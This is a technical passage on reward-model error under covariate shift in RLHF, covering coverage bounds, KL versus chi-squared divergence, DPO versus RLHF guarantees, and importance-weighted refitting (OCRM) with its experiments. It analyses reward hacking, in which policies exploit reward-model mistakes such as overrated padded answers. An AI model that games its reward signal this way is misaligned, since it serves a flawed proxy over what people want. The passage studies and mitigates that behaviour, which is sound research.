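Take a single prompt again, and let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the density ratio. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ turns an average over the current policy's responses into a weighted average over the reference policy's:

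$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)\,e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e].$$

This step is exact as long as the reference policy can produce every response that the current policy can. Language models ordinarily meet this condition because they assign every token a nonzero probability.

The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

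$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]}.$$

The second factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The first depends only on the two policies. Because $w$ has an average of 1 under the reference policy, its mean square is 1 plus its variance. Statisticians call this variance the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence:

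$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2] - 1.$$

The result is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Tang and colleagues call $C$ the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the policies are identical and grows as the current policy gives more probability to responses that are rare in the training data.

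$C^2$ also equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]$, the average density ratio over the current policy's responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) uses $C^2$ as its coverage coefficient. One practical way to estimate $C$ is to sample responses from the current policy, average their ratios and take the square root. Samples from the reference policy would be much less useful, because they seldom include the responses with the largest ratios.

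### Checking the bound

In the three-answer example, the reward model overrates padded answers by 4 points and scores the others correctly. Padded answers make up 1% of the training distribution, so the root-mean-square training error is $\sqrt{0.01\times 16} = 0.4$. At $\beta=1$, the density ratios are 0.74 for ordinary answers, 2.02 for thorough ones and 14.9 for padded ones. This gives

$$C^2 = 0.90\times 0.74^2 + 0.09\times 2.02^2 + 0.01\times 14.9^2 \approx 3.09,$$

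so $C$ is 1.76 and the bound is 0.70. The actual average error is 4 points on 15% of answers, or 0.60.

| $\beta$ | $C$ | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

The bound is ten times too high at the start and almost exact at $\beta=0.5$. Cauchy-Schwarz becomes an equality when the density ratio is proportional to the size of the reward model's error, so this is the worst case. There is no reason to expect it in most applications of covariate shift, but in RLHF, optimization raises the density ratio of overrated responses because the reward model overrates them. A worst-case bound is therefore less pessimistic in RLHF than elsewhere, at least for overestimates.

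When there are many prompts, the density ratio is the product of a prompt ratio, $\rho(x)/\rho_{\text{label}}(x)$, and the response ratio. Tang and colleagues define $C_{\text{prompt}}$ as the root-mean-square of the prompt ratio over the labelled prompts, and $C_{\text{pol}}$ as the largest single-prompt value of $C$. They prove $C \le C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{pol}}$. The split helps diagnose problems because developers can bring $C_{\text{prompt}}$ down to 1 by training the policy on the prompts they labelled.

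The product can overstate the shift considerably. Suppose 90% of the labelled prompts are casual chat and 10% are coding questions, while reinforcement learning uses equal numbers of both. Then $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.67. If the policy has drifted as far as in the $\beta=0.5$ row on coding prompts and only as far as in the $\beta=1$ row on chat, the product is 12.0 and the exact $C$ is 11.4. If the two amounts of drift are swapped, the product is still 12.0 but the exact $C$ is 4.7, because the larger drift affects prompts that the labelled data cover well.

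Tang and colleagues' full theorem includes three sources of error in estimating a policy's quality: reward shift, evaluation on a limited sample of prompts and responses, and clipping of extreme log-ratios when computing the KL penalty. Testing on more prompts reduces the sampling error but not the reward-shift error. Developers can reduce the latter by collecting comparisons that improve the reward model's fit or that come from a distribution closer to the current policy's.

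### Why a small KL divergence isn't enough

Developers usually monitor the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log w$ over the current policy's responses, whereas $C^2$ is the average of $w$ itself. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$C \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

A large KL divergence therefore guarantees a large $C$. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports average divergences between 27 and 69 nats in models trained to summarize text. Even at 27 nats, $C$ is at least 700,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the training error would have to be about one in a million for the bound to be informative. At divergences this large, the bound helps explain which quantities matter, but it can't be used to certify a reward model.

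A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small $C$. Suppose the policy moves 1% of its probability onto an event that had a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, and scales everything else down slightly. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\log 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}.$$

The event has a density ratio of ten million and contributes $0.01^2/10^{-9} = 100{,}000$ to $C^2$, which makes $C$ about 316. KL divergence uses only the logarithm of the ratio, so making the event a thousand times rarer would add only 0.07 nats to the divergence but would raise $C$ to 10,000.

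Whether this matters depends on how large the errors can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1 in size, so moving 1% of the probability can change the average error by at most 0.02. But if the root-mean-square training error is 0.1, the bound is about 32. It is this loose because the derivation doesn't use the fact that rewards are bounded, so it allows an error of 3,000 points on an event this rare.

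If no error is larger than $B$ in size, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average error can change by at most $B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit is informative early in training, but once the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, it is weaker than the obvious limit of $2B$.

Unbounded errors are more dangerous. Suppose the chance that a reference response's error exceeds $t$ points is $1/t^3$. Errors above a million points then occur once in $10^{18}$ responses and average 1.5 million points. A policy that gives such responses once in 100,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its average error rises by 15 points. $C$ is 10,000 in this case, so the $\chi^2$ divergence is large even though the KL divergence is close to zero.

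Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen whenever the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the errors cause the heavy tail and the true reward is light-tailed, that policy may be no better than the reference policy. With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence implies a small change in the average. For instance, if the chance of exceeding $t$ points were $e^{-t}$, moving the same one-in-100,000 share above a million points would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

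The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared light-tailed. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 ordinary responses were approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points on average. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a search can miss sequences with higher scores. Developers also commonly clip or normalize rewards, as Song and colleagues note, which rules out the extreme case. In practice, the more likely danger is the one in the three-answer example, where bounded errors become common because the policy moves a long way.

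### A model that can't fit and data that aren't there

The bound treats all training error alike, but a reward model might be wrong about the current policy's responses for two different reasons. It may be misspecified, or it may be able to match the raters everywhere but have too few training comparisons of the kinds of responses the current policy produces.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the best way to weight training data under covariate shift depends on whether the model is correctly specified. The best parameters for a misspecified model depend on the input distribution, even with unlimited data. Weighting by the density ratio is asymptotically optimal in that case, whereas unweighted fitting is asymptotically optimal for a correctly specified model. With moderate amounts of data, Shimodaira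 found that the best weights lie between uniform weights and the full density ratio.

A simplified reward model shows how much misspecification can matter. Suppose the model can only score a response as a constant $k$ times its length, and that ordinary, thorough and padded answers have lengths 0, 1 and 3. The scores in the three-answer example correspond to $k=1$. Raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1.

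With unlimited comparisons from the reference policy, the best fit is $k=0.30$. Of the pairs containing two different types, 89% compare an ordinary answer with a thorough one, which is longer and better. With unlimited comparisons from the $\beta=0.5$ policy, the best fit is $k=-0.45$, because 91% of such pairs include a padded answer, which is longer and worse. The raters' standards are the same in both cases. A positive $k$ overrates padded answers and a negative $k$ ranks thorough answers below ordinary ones, so neither value is right everywhere.

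Now suppose the reward model can give each type its own score. It can then match the raters exactly, and with enough comparisons from either policy it will learn the correct scores. But in a set of 50 reference comparisons, there is a 37% chance that none compares a padded answer with another type. The score for padded answers then depends on how the model extrapolates, and it may well extrapolate from length.

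Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, calculate the cost of missing data for correctly specified models. After fitting on $n$ examples, the excess loss on the new distribution is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

$\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and new distributions. They measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter, and hence how much information a typical example provides about it. The trace $\operatorname{Tr}$, the sum of the product's diagonal entries, is large when predictions on the new inputs depend on parameters about which the training data contain little information.

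The three-answer example has two free scores, because the zero point is arbitrary. The trace is 2 if the policy is unchanged and about 18 for the $\beta=0.5$ policy, so the reward model needs roughly nine times as many reference comparisons to predict choices equally well on the new responses. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method of using the labelled data does better by more than a constant factor. Their result doesn't require a bounded density ratio, because a correctly specified model can learn about rare inputs from common ones that involve the same parameters.

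An unbounded ratio doesn't always mean poor coverage, either. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and new inputs have density $-\log x$. The ratio grows without limit near zero, but $C$ is only $\sqrt2$ because inputs with very large ratios are rare under both distributions.

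It isn't settled which of these accounts better fits a large reward model. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) counters that misspecification also occurs in over-parameterized models, those with more parameters than their data require. Even a large reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent raters who, on average, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best compromise then depends on which pairs the raters see most often.

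Both problems are probably present in practice. With more reference comparisons, the training error in Tang and colleagues' bound would eventually fall to zero for the model with separate scores, but it would never fall below about 0.28 for the length-only model. A growing $C$ would keep multiplying that remaining error.

### Which policies the data have to cover

So far, $C$ has described one policy. A guarantee for a training method has to hold for whichever policy the method produces, so theorists classify conditions by how many policies the data must cover.

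Global coverage is demanding because it requires a single limit on the density ratio that holds for every policy and every response. If any distribution over responses counts as a policy, one policy always gives the response that the reference policy is least likely to give. The limit must then be at least 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of that response, which is 100 in the three-answer example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens, and the limit would have to be at least that large.

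Local coverage requires a bounded density ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy, while single-policy coverage requires it only for the one policy developers want to match.

Song and colleagues use these conditions to compare RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. The tilting formula implies that a policy's score for a response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Song and colleagues assume that each method's learned scores have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, then ask how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one on the penalized objective.

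DPO has a guarantee only under global coverage, where its shortfall is at most proportional to the global limit times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof uses a reference policy that gives responses A and B but never C. Suppose that at $\beta=1$, DPO learns scores for A and B that are both 0.1 too low. The probabilities of A and B fall by about 9.5%, and the lost probability goes to C. The squared error is only 0.01, and the comparison loss doesn't change because the difference between A and B is still correct. But the KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy never gives C, so the penalized objective is minus infinity.

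RLHF can make do with local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. Suppose they lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy does at least as well on its objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r_\phi] \;\le\; 2R'.$$

The policy therefore stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference policy, and the data only have to cover policies within that distance. The shortfall is at most proportional to the local limit times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. RLHF has this advantage because it samples from the current policy and computes the penalty on those samples. DPO restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset, which in the example never include C.

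The separation is clear mathematically, but its size in practice is less so. Real language models give every response some probability, so DPO's penalty never becomes infinite. The local limit for RLHF can also be enormous. Huang and colleagues note that the density ratio under a KL penalty can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the scores. With $R=3$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is about $10^{13}$.

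Song and colleagues' experiments support the direction of the result. They added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on samples from the current policy, and trained summarization models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42% to 46%. For the larger model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate rose from 44% to 51%. The new samples were unlabelled, so the improvement came from restraining the policy and not from learning more about what raters want.

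Neither method has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage. Such a guarantee would be valuable because a good policy may be much easier to cover than a bad one. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives thorough answers has a $C^2$ of 11, while one that always gives padded answers has a $C^2$ of 100. To match the thorough policy, an algorithm with a single-policy guarantee would need a number of comparisons proportional to that policy's $C^2$. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't achieve this, because a limit on KL divergence still allows very large density ratios. Huang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a method that penalizes $\chi^2$ divergence as well as KL divergence.

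### Errors that comparisons don't reveal

Developers can compute the density ratio but not the training error that $C$ multiplies. Tang and colleagues define this error relative to the true reward and acknowledge that preference labels typically don't reveal it.

Part of the difficulty is harmless. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores inflates the training error without changing the trained policy. One can avoid this by asking how much the reward model overstates the policy's improvement over the reference policy. The same derivation, with $w-1$ in place of $w$, gives for a single prompt

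$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\times\;\mathrm{SD}_{\text{ref}}(e).$$

Adding a constant to $e$ does not change its standard deviation $\mathrm{SD}_{\text{ref}}(e)$. This version of the bound is also tighter in the three-answer example. At $\beta=1$, it gives 0.58 when the actual overstatement is 0.56, and before optimization it correctly gives zero.

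Large differences in reward are harder to infer from raters' choices than small ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters pick a response that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time and one that is 8 points better 99.97% of the time. A reward model that mistakes one difference for the other is off by 3 points but predicts almost the same choices. Huang and colleagues' guarantee therefore contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is now the range of the true reward. For a range of 5, the factor is about 22,000. They describe this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

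The most serious gap is between the raters' choices and the true reward. The error $e$ is the sum of a fitting error and a rater error. The fitting error is the difference between the reward model's score and the score that would reproduce the raters' choices. The rater error is the difference between that second score and the true reward. Comparisons provide evidence only about the fitting error, but $C$ multiplies both. If raters overrated padded answers by 4 points and the reward model copied them perfectly, the fitting error would be zero on every policy's responses, and every number in the table above would be the same.

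## Reweighting old comparisons toward the current policy

The density ratio can help reduce the reward model's error as well as bound it. For each response in the existing comparisons, developers can compute how much more likely the current policy is to give it than the reference policy was. If they weight each comparison in proportion to these ratios, a method called importance weighting, the old data can stand in for new data without further sampling or labelling. This can reduce only the fitting error, because the labels still come from the same raters.

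### The weight on a comparison

When a policy $\pi$ writes both responses independently, the probability of a comparison in which $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is proportional to

$$\rho(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x).$$

The weight on a comparison is this quantity for the current policy divided by the same quantity for the reference policy:

$$\omega = \frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)}{\rho(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)} = w(y_w)\,w(y_l).$$

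The weight is the product of the two responses' density ratios. The prompt probability cancels if developers train the policy on the same distribution of prompts they labelled. The preference probability cancels because covariate shift assumes that raters judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. If raters who used to choose $y_w$ 73% of the time now chose it 50% of the time, the correct weight would be 0.68 times as large, and developers couldn't know this without new labels.

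Multiplying each comparison's loss by $\omega$ gives

$$L_\pi(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_{\text{ref}}}\big[\omega\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which equals the average loss on comparisons between the current policy's responses. With unlimited data, a misspecified reward model fitted this way gets the best parameters for the current policy instead of the best ones for the reference policy. For the length-only reward model in the last section, weighting reference comparisons toward the $\beta=0.5$ policy would change the coefficient on length from 0.30 to −0.45, the value that fresh comparisons from that policy would give.

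### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

In July 2025, Ackermann and colleagues turned this into a training method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). Ideally, developers would refit the reward model after every policy update, but this would take far too much computation. OCRM instead works in rounds:

1. Fit the reward model to the original comparisons, using weights for the current policy. In the first round every weight is 1.
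2. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO for a fixed number of samples, 100,000 in most of the experiments. The KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of the round, not from the original reference policy.
3. Reset the optimizer and the value function, a network that PPO uses to predict the average score, then begin the next round.

The weights always compare the current policy with the original reference policy, which generated the responses. The KL penalty instead measures divergence from the current policy because, as Ackermann and colleagues reason, the refitted reward model is accurate there.

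In the three-answer example with unlimited data, the length-only reward model is refit starting from the $\beta=0.5$ policy, which gives padded answers 72% of the time. The refit gives length a coefficient of −0.45. Another round of training at $\beta=0.5$ cuts padded answers to 19% and raises the true reward from −0.60 to about 0. Further rounds settle at about 83% ordinary, 13% thorough and 4% padded answers, with a true reward of 0.095. Ordinary training passed through almost the same mix near $\beta=2.2$, where its true reward peaked. The reward can't go higher because a reward model based only on length can't favour thorough answers while penalizing padded ones. Ackermann and colleagues likewise caution that the correction doesn't guarantee reaching the best policy.

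They also bound the error from having limited data. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the parameters fitted to $N$ weighted comparisons and $\phi^*$ the best available parameters for the current policy. If no loss exceeds $C_l$ and no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_\pi(\tilde\phi) - L_\pi(\phi^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family of reward models can fit random noise in $N$ examples. It shrinks as $N$ grows, so the bound goes to zero. For unweighted training without a shift, the bound is the same with $W=1$. The second term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a weight limit ten times as large requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

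In the example, a pair of padded answers has the largest weight, about 223 at $\beta=1$ and 5,200 at $\beta=0.5$. If the scores range from 0 to 3, getting the second term below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 7,000 comparisons without a shift, 340 million at $\beta=1$ and 185 billion at $\beta=0.5$. These numbers are far too high as forecasts because the bound is calculated as though every comparison could have the largest weight. The typical spread of the weights gives a better estimate.

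### How many comparisons the weighted data are worth

A weighted average is less reliable than an ordinary average of the same number of examples, because a few examples may account for most of it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \omega_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\omega^2]} = \frac{n}{C^4}.$$

If ten of 1,000 comparisons have equal, nonzero weights and the rest have weights of zero, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is ten. For a single prompt, the mean square of one response's density ratio is $C^2$, as in the last section. A comparison contains two independent responses, so the mean square of its weight is $C^4$.

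At $\beta=1$, $C^4$ is 9.6, so 1,000 comparisons are worth about 105. At $\beta=0.5$, $C^4$ is about 2,700, so 10,000 comparisons are worth about 4.

The loss depends on what is being estimated, though. Pairs of padded answers make up about half of the $\beta=0.5$ policy's pairs but only one in 10,000 of the reference policy's. A dataset of 10,000 might contain one such pair, with a weight of 5,200, but the length-only model would learn nothing from it because both answers have the same length. For that model's single coefficient, 10,000 weighted comparisons give a standard error of about 0.08, the same precision as about 370 new comparisons from the current policy would give. A large reward model has much more to learn, including how padded answers differ from each other, so it probably loses more.

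*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that, even in a general worst case, a sample size much larger than the mean squared weight guarantees accurate estimates of bounded quantities. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a less demanding threshold, showing that about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two thresholds differ because squaring the weights lets rare, enormous ones dominate, while KL divergence averages their logarithms.

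Even the lower threshold is a serious obstacle for language models. A comparison has two responses, so its KL divergence is twice the policy's. OCRM's main experiments used 278,496 comparisons, enough for a policy about 6 nats from the reference policy. The summarization policies that Song and colleagues trained were 27 to 69 nats away, and the threshold at 27 nats is about $10^{23}$ comparisons.

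### Flattened and relative weights

Developers can make the weights more uniform if they accept some bias. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, divide the error of a weighted loss into bias from inaccurate ratios and random fluctuation from limited data. In RLHF, the exact ratios are available, so the bias can be zero. But a few heavy weights can make the fluctuation so large that a deliberately inaccurate ratio is the better choice. Researchers make the same tradeoff elsewhere in reinforcement learning for language models. According to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with raw ratios is unstable, so methods used in practice limit them.

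Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta=1$ the weights are unchanged, and at $\eta=0$ they are all equal. The bias has a simple interpretation. Reference responses weighted by $w^\eta$ follow the distribution

$$\pi_\eta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\eta}\,\pi(y)^{\eta},$$

so flattening fits the reward model for a policy partway between the reference policy and the current one. If the current policy is the ideal solution at penalty $\beta$, then $\pi_\eta$ is the ideal solution at penalty $\beta/\eta$. The table applies this to 10,000 comparisons weighted toward the $\beta=0.5$ policy.

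| Exponent $\eta$ | Effective comparisons | Policy the fit is aimed at | Ordinary / thorough / padded | Best length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $\beta=0.5$ | 16% / 12% / 72% | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1,045 | $\beta=1$ | 67% / 18% / 15% | −0.23 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | $\beta=500$ | 90% / 9% / 1% | 0.30 |

An exponent of 0.5 is a good compromise here because it raises the effective number of comparisons from 4 to about 1,000 and still gives length a negative coefficient. An exponent of 0.001 recovers all of the data but removes the correction. Shimodaira found that intermediate weights work best with moderate amounts of data. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) similarly finds that the standard weights are often not optimal for finite datasets, and that estimating better ones generally improves results when researchers retrain a network's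 last layer.

Relative weights put a ceiling on the ratio instead. They compare the current policy's data with a mixture of old and new data, where a fraction $\alpha$ is old:

$$\omega_\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\omega} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, no weight exceeds 10. In the example at $\beta=0.5$, this makes 10,000 comparisons worth about 520 instead of 4. Liu and colleagues instead use relative ratios to estimate an unknown ratio that may have no upper limit. The relative ratio is bounded and smoother, so they estimate it first, truncate it and then convert it back to the original ratio.

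### What the OCRM experiments found

Ackermann and colleagues began with a simple task in which an action is a point in a square, the reward is a bumpy surface over it, and the initial policy picks points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model has a single layer of four hidden units, too few to reproduce the surface everywhere. It starts out accurate on the initial policy's points but gets worse as the policy moves, and ordinary PPO stops improving. When the reward model is refit every 200,000 samples using raw importance weights, the policy gets close to the best possible reward in three rounds. This demonstrates the theory clearly, but the weights stay manageable because actions have only two coordinates.

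The language-model experiments used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a gold reward model replaced the raters. This model, an 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork, labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. It then evaluated the trained policies, and the table shows how often it scored a policy's response above the dataset's reference response.

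| Task | Policy | Ordinary RL | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

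The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. All other rows come from one seed. The summarization gains are probably too large to be due to chance, but the chat gains of 2 to 4 points are much less certain. OCRM also beat a baseline that adds synthetic labels to the policy's own outputs. OCRM added about 100 minutes to a nine-hour training run, mostly to refit the reward model.

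To check that the results didn't depend on Skywork, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both labeller and judge. The win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for two rounds of OCRM and 70.4% for three. In a longer run with the gold model, the fifth round raised the win rate only from 74.4% to 74.9%.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

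All of these language-model experiments used $\eta=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.9$. With flattening alone, a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as probable under the current policy would have a weight of only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. The ceiling lowers this to at most $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less probable would have a weight of 0.905. The reward model is therefore fitted to almost the same data with almost the same emphasis as before.

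Ackermann and colleagues suggest that, since chat responses have 106 tokens, this exponent roughly corresponds to the geometric mean of the tokens' density ratios. But the geometric mean over 106 tokens requires an exponent of 0.0094, and even the mean over both responses in a pair requires 0.0047. The weights they used are several times flatter than either exponent would give.

If the weights caused the gain, one might expect stronger weights to help more, at least until their variance became a problem. A test of four exponents, with $\alpha=1$ and two rounds of training, shows no such pattern. The win rates were 74.3% at $\eta=0.001$, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. The differences among the four exponents are about as large as random seeds would produce. The range includes settings in which the weights matter, since at $\eta=0.03$ the same ratio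 of $e^{100}$ becomes a weight of 20.

OCRM also changes the KL penalty and resets parts of the optimizer. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one seed each.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved to a later policy | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

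Two rounds of OCRM gain 9.0 points over PPO, and three rounds gain 12.1. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 points of each of these gains. The remaining 1.1 and 4.2 points are hard to distinguish from variation between seeds. Moving the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, but it isn't equivalent to weakening the penalty. Lowering $\beta$ also improved PPO, though not to OCRM's level.

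The refit could also help for a reason unrelated to the weights. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make different random mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may lose some of that advantage. Running the full procedure with $\eta=0$ would isolate the effect of the weights, because it would keep the refits, the resets and the moving KL reference but weight all comparisons equally. The published ablations don't include this run. The language-model results are therefore good evidence for OCRM as a complete procedure but weak evidence for importance weighting. They don't rule out a benefit from weighting either, because none of the experiments used anything close to full-strength weights on a language model.

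In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B to summarize with Dr.GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. The final win rate was 21.0%, and adding OCRM raised it to 57.6% in a single run. But the win rate without OCRM had reached 55.8% before it collapsed, so stopping training at the right time would have worked nearly as well. The study doesn't report OCRM's best win rate during training. It also describes OCRM as retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses, which differs from the original algorithm.

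Ono and colleagues also measured how often the reward model and the gold model agreed on pairs of the policy's own responses. Agreement averaged only 52.9% over Dr.GRPO training, barely better than guessing. Agreement fell faster for a 1-billion-parameter reward model than for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. These results directly measure the kind of decline that the covariate-shift account predicts.

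The paper's own remedy, SignCert-PO, applies weights when updating the policy instead of when fitting the reward model. A policy update makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the direction of that update, and gives less weight to responses where a small change would be enough. Average agreement with the gold model rose to between 60% and 65%, depending on the setting, and the win rate reached 60.0% without refitting the reward model. Combining SignCert-PO with OCRM gave a win rate of 62.3%, so OCRM's correction added little once the policy updates were more cautious.

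### Importance weights in deep networks

Stronger weights might have little effect on a large reward model anyway. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and scaled down the loss on one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks called dogs. After enough passes through the data, the effect disappeared. With a majority vote over nine seeds for each weight, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while individual networks that differed only in seed agreed on 78%. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading effect.

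Once a network classifies an example correctly by a large margin $m$, its logistic loss on that example is approximately $e^{-m}$. Giving the example a weight of 100 changes the loss to $e^{-(m-4.6)}$, which is the same as reducing the margin by 4.6. A network that can separate all its training examples keeps increasing its margins, so eventually a difference of 4.6 doesn't matter. A misspecified model can't do this because it has to get some examples wrong, and the weights influence which ones.

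Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a version of this for linear models. When a linear model can separate the data, the weights change how quickly training approaches the final decision boundary but not where that boundary is. When it can't, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data it can't separate. This resembles the last section's distinction between correctly specified and misspecified models, but it depends on whether the model can separate its training set, not on whether it could represent the raters perfectly. Byrd and Lipton tested the difference by giving 5% of their training images the wrong labels. No classifier could have predicted those labels in advance, but the network memorized them, and the weights still had little effect.

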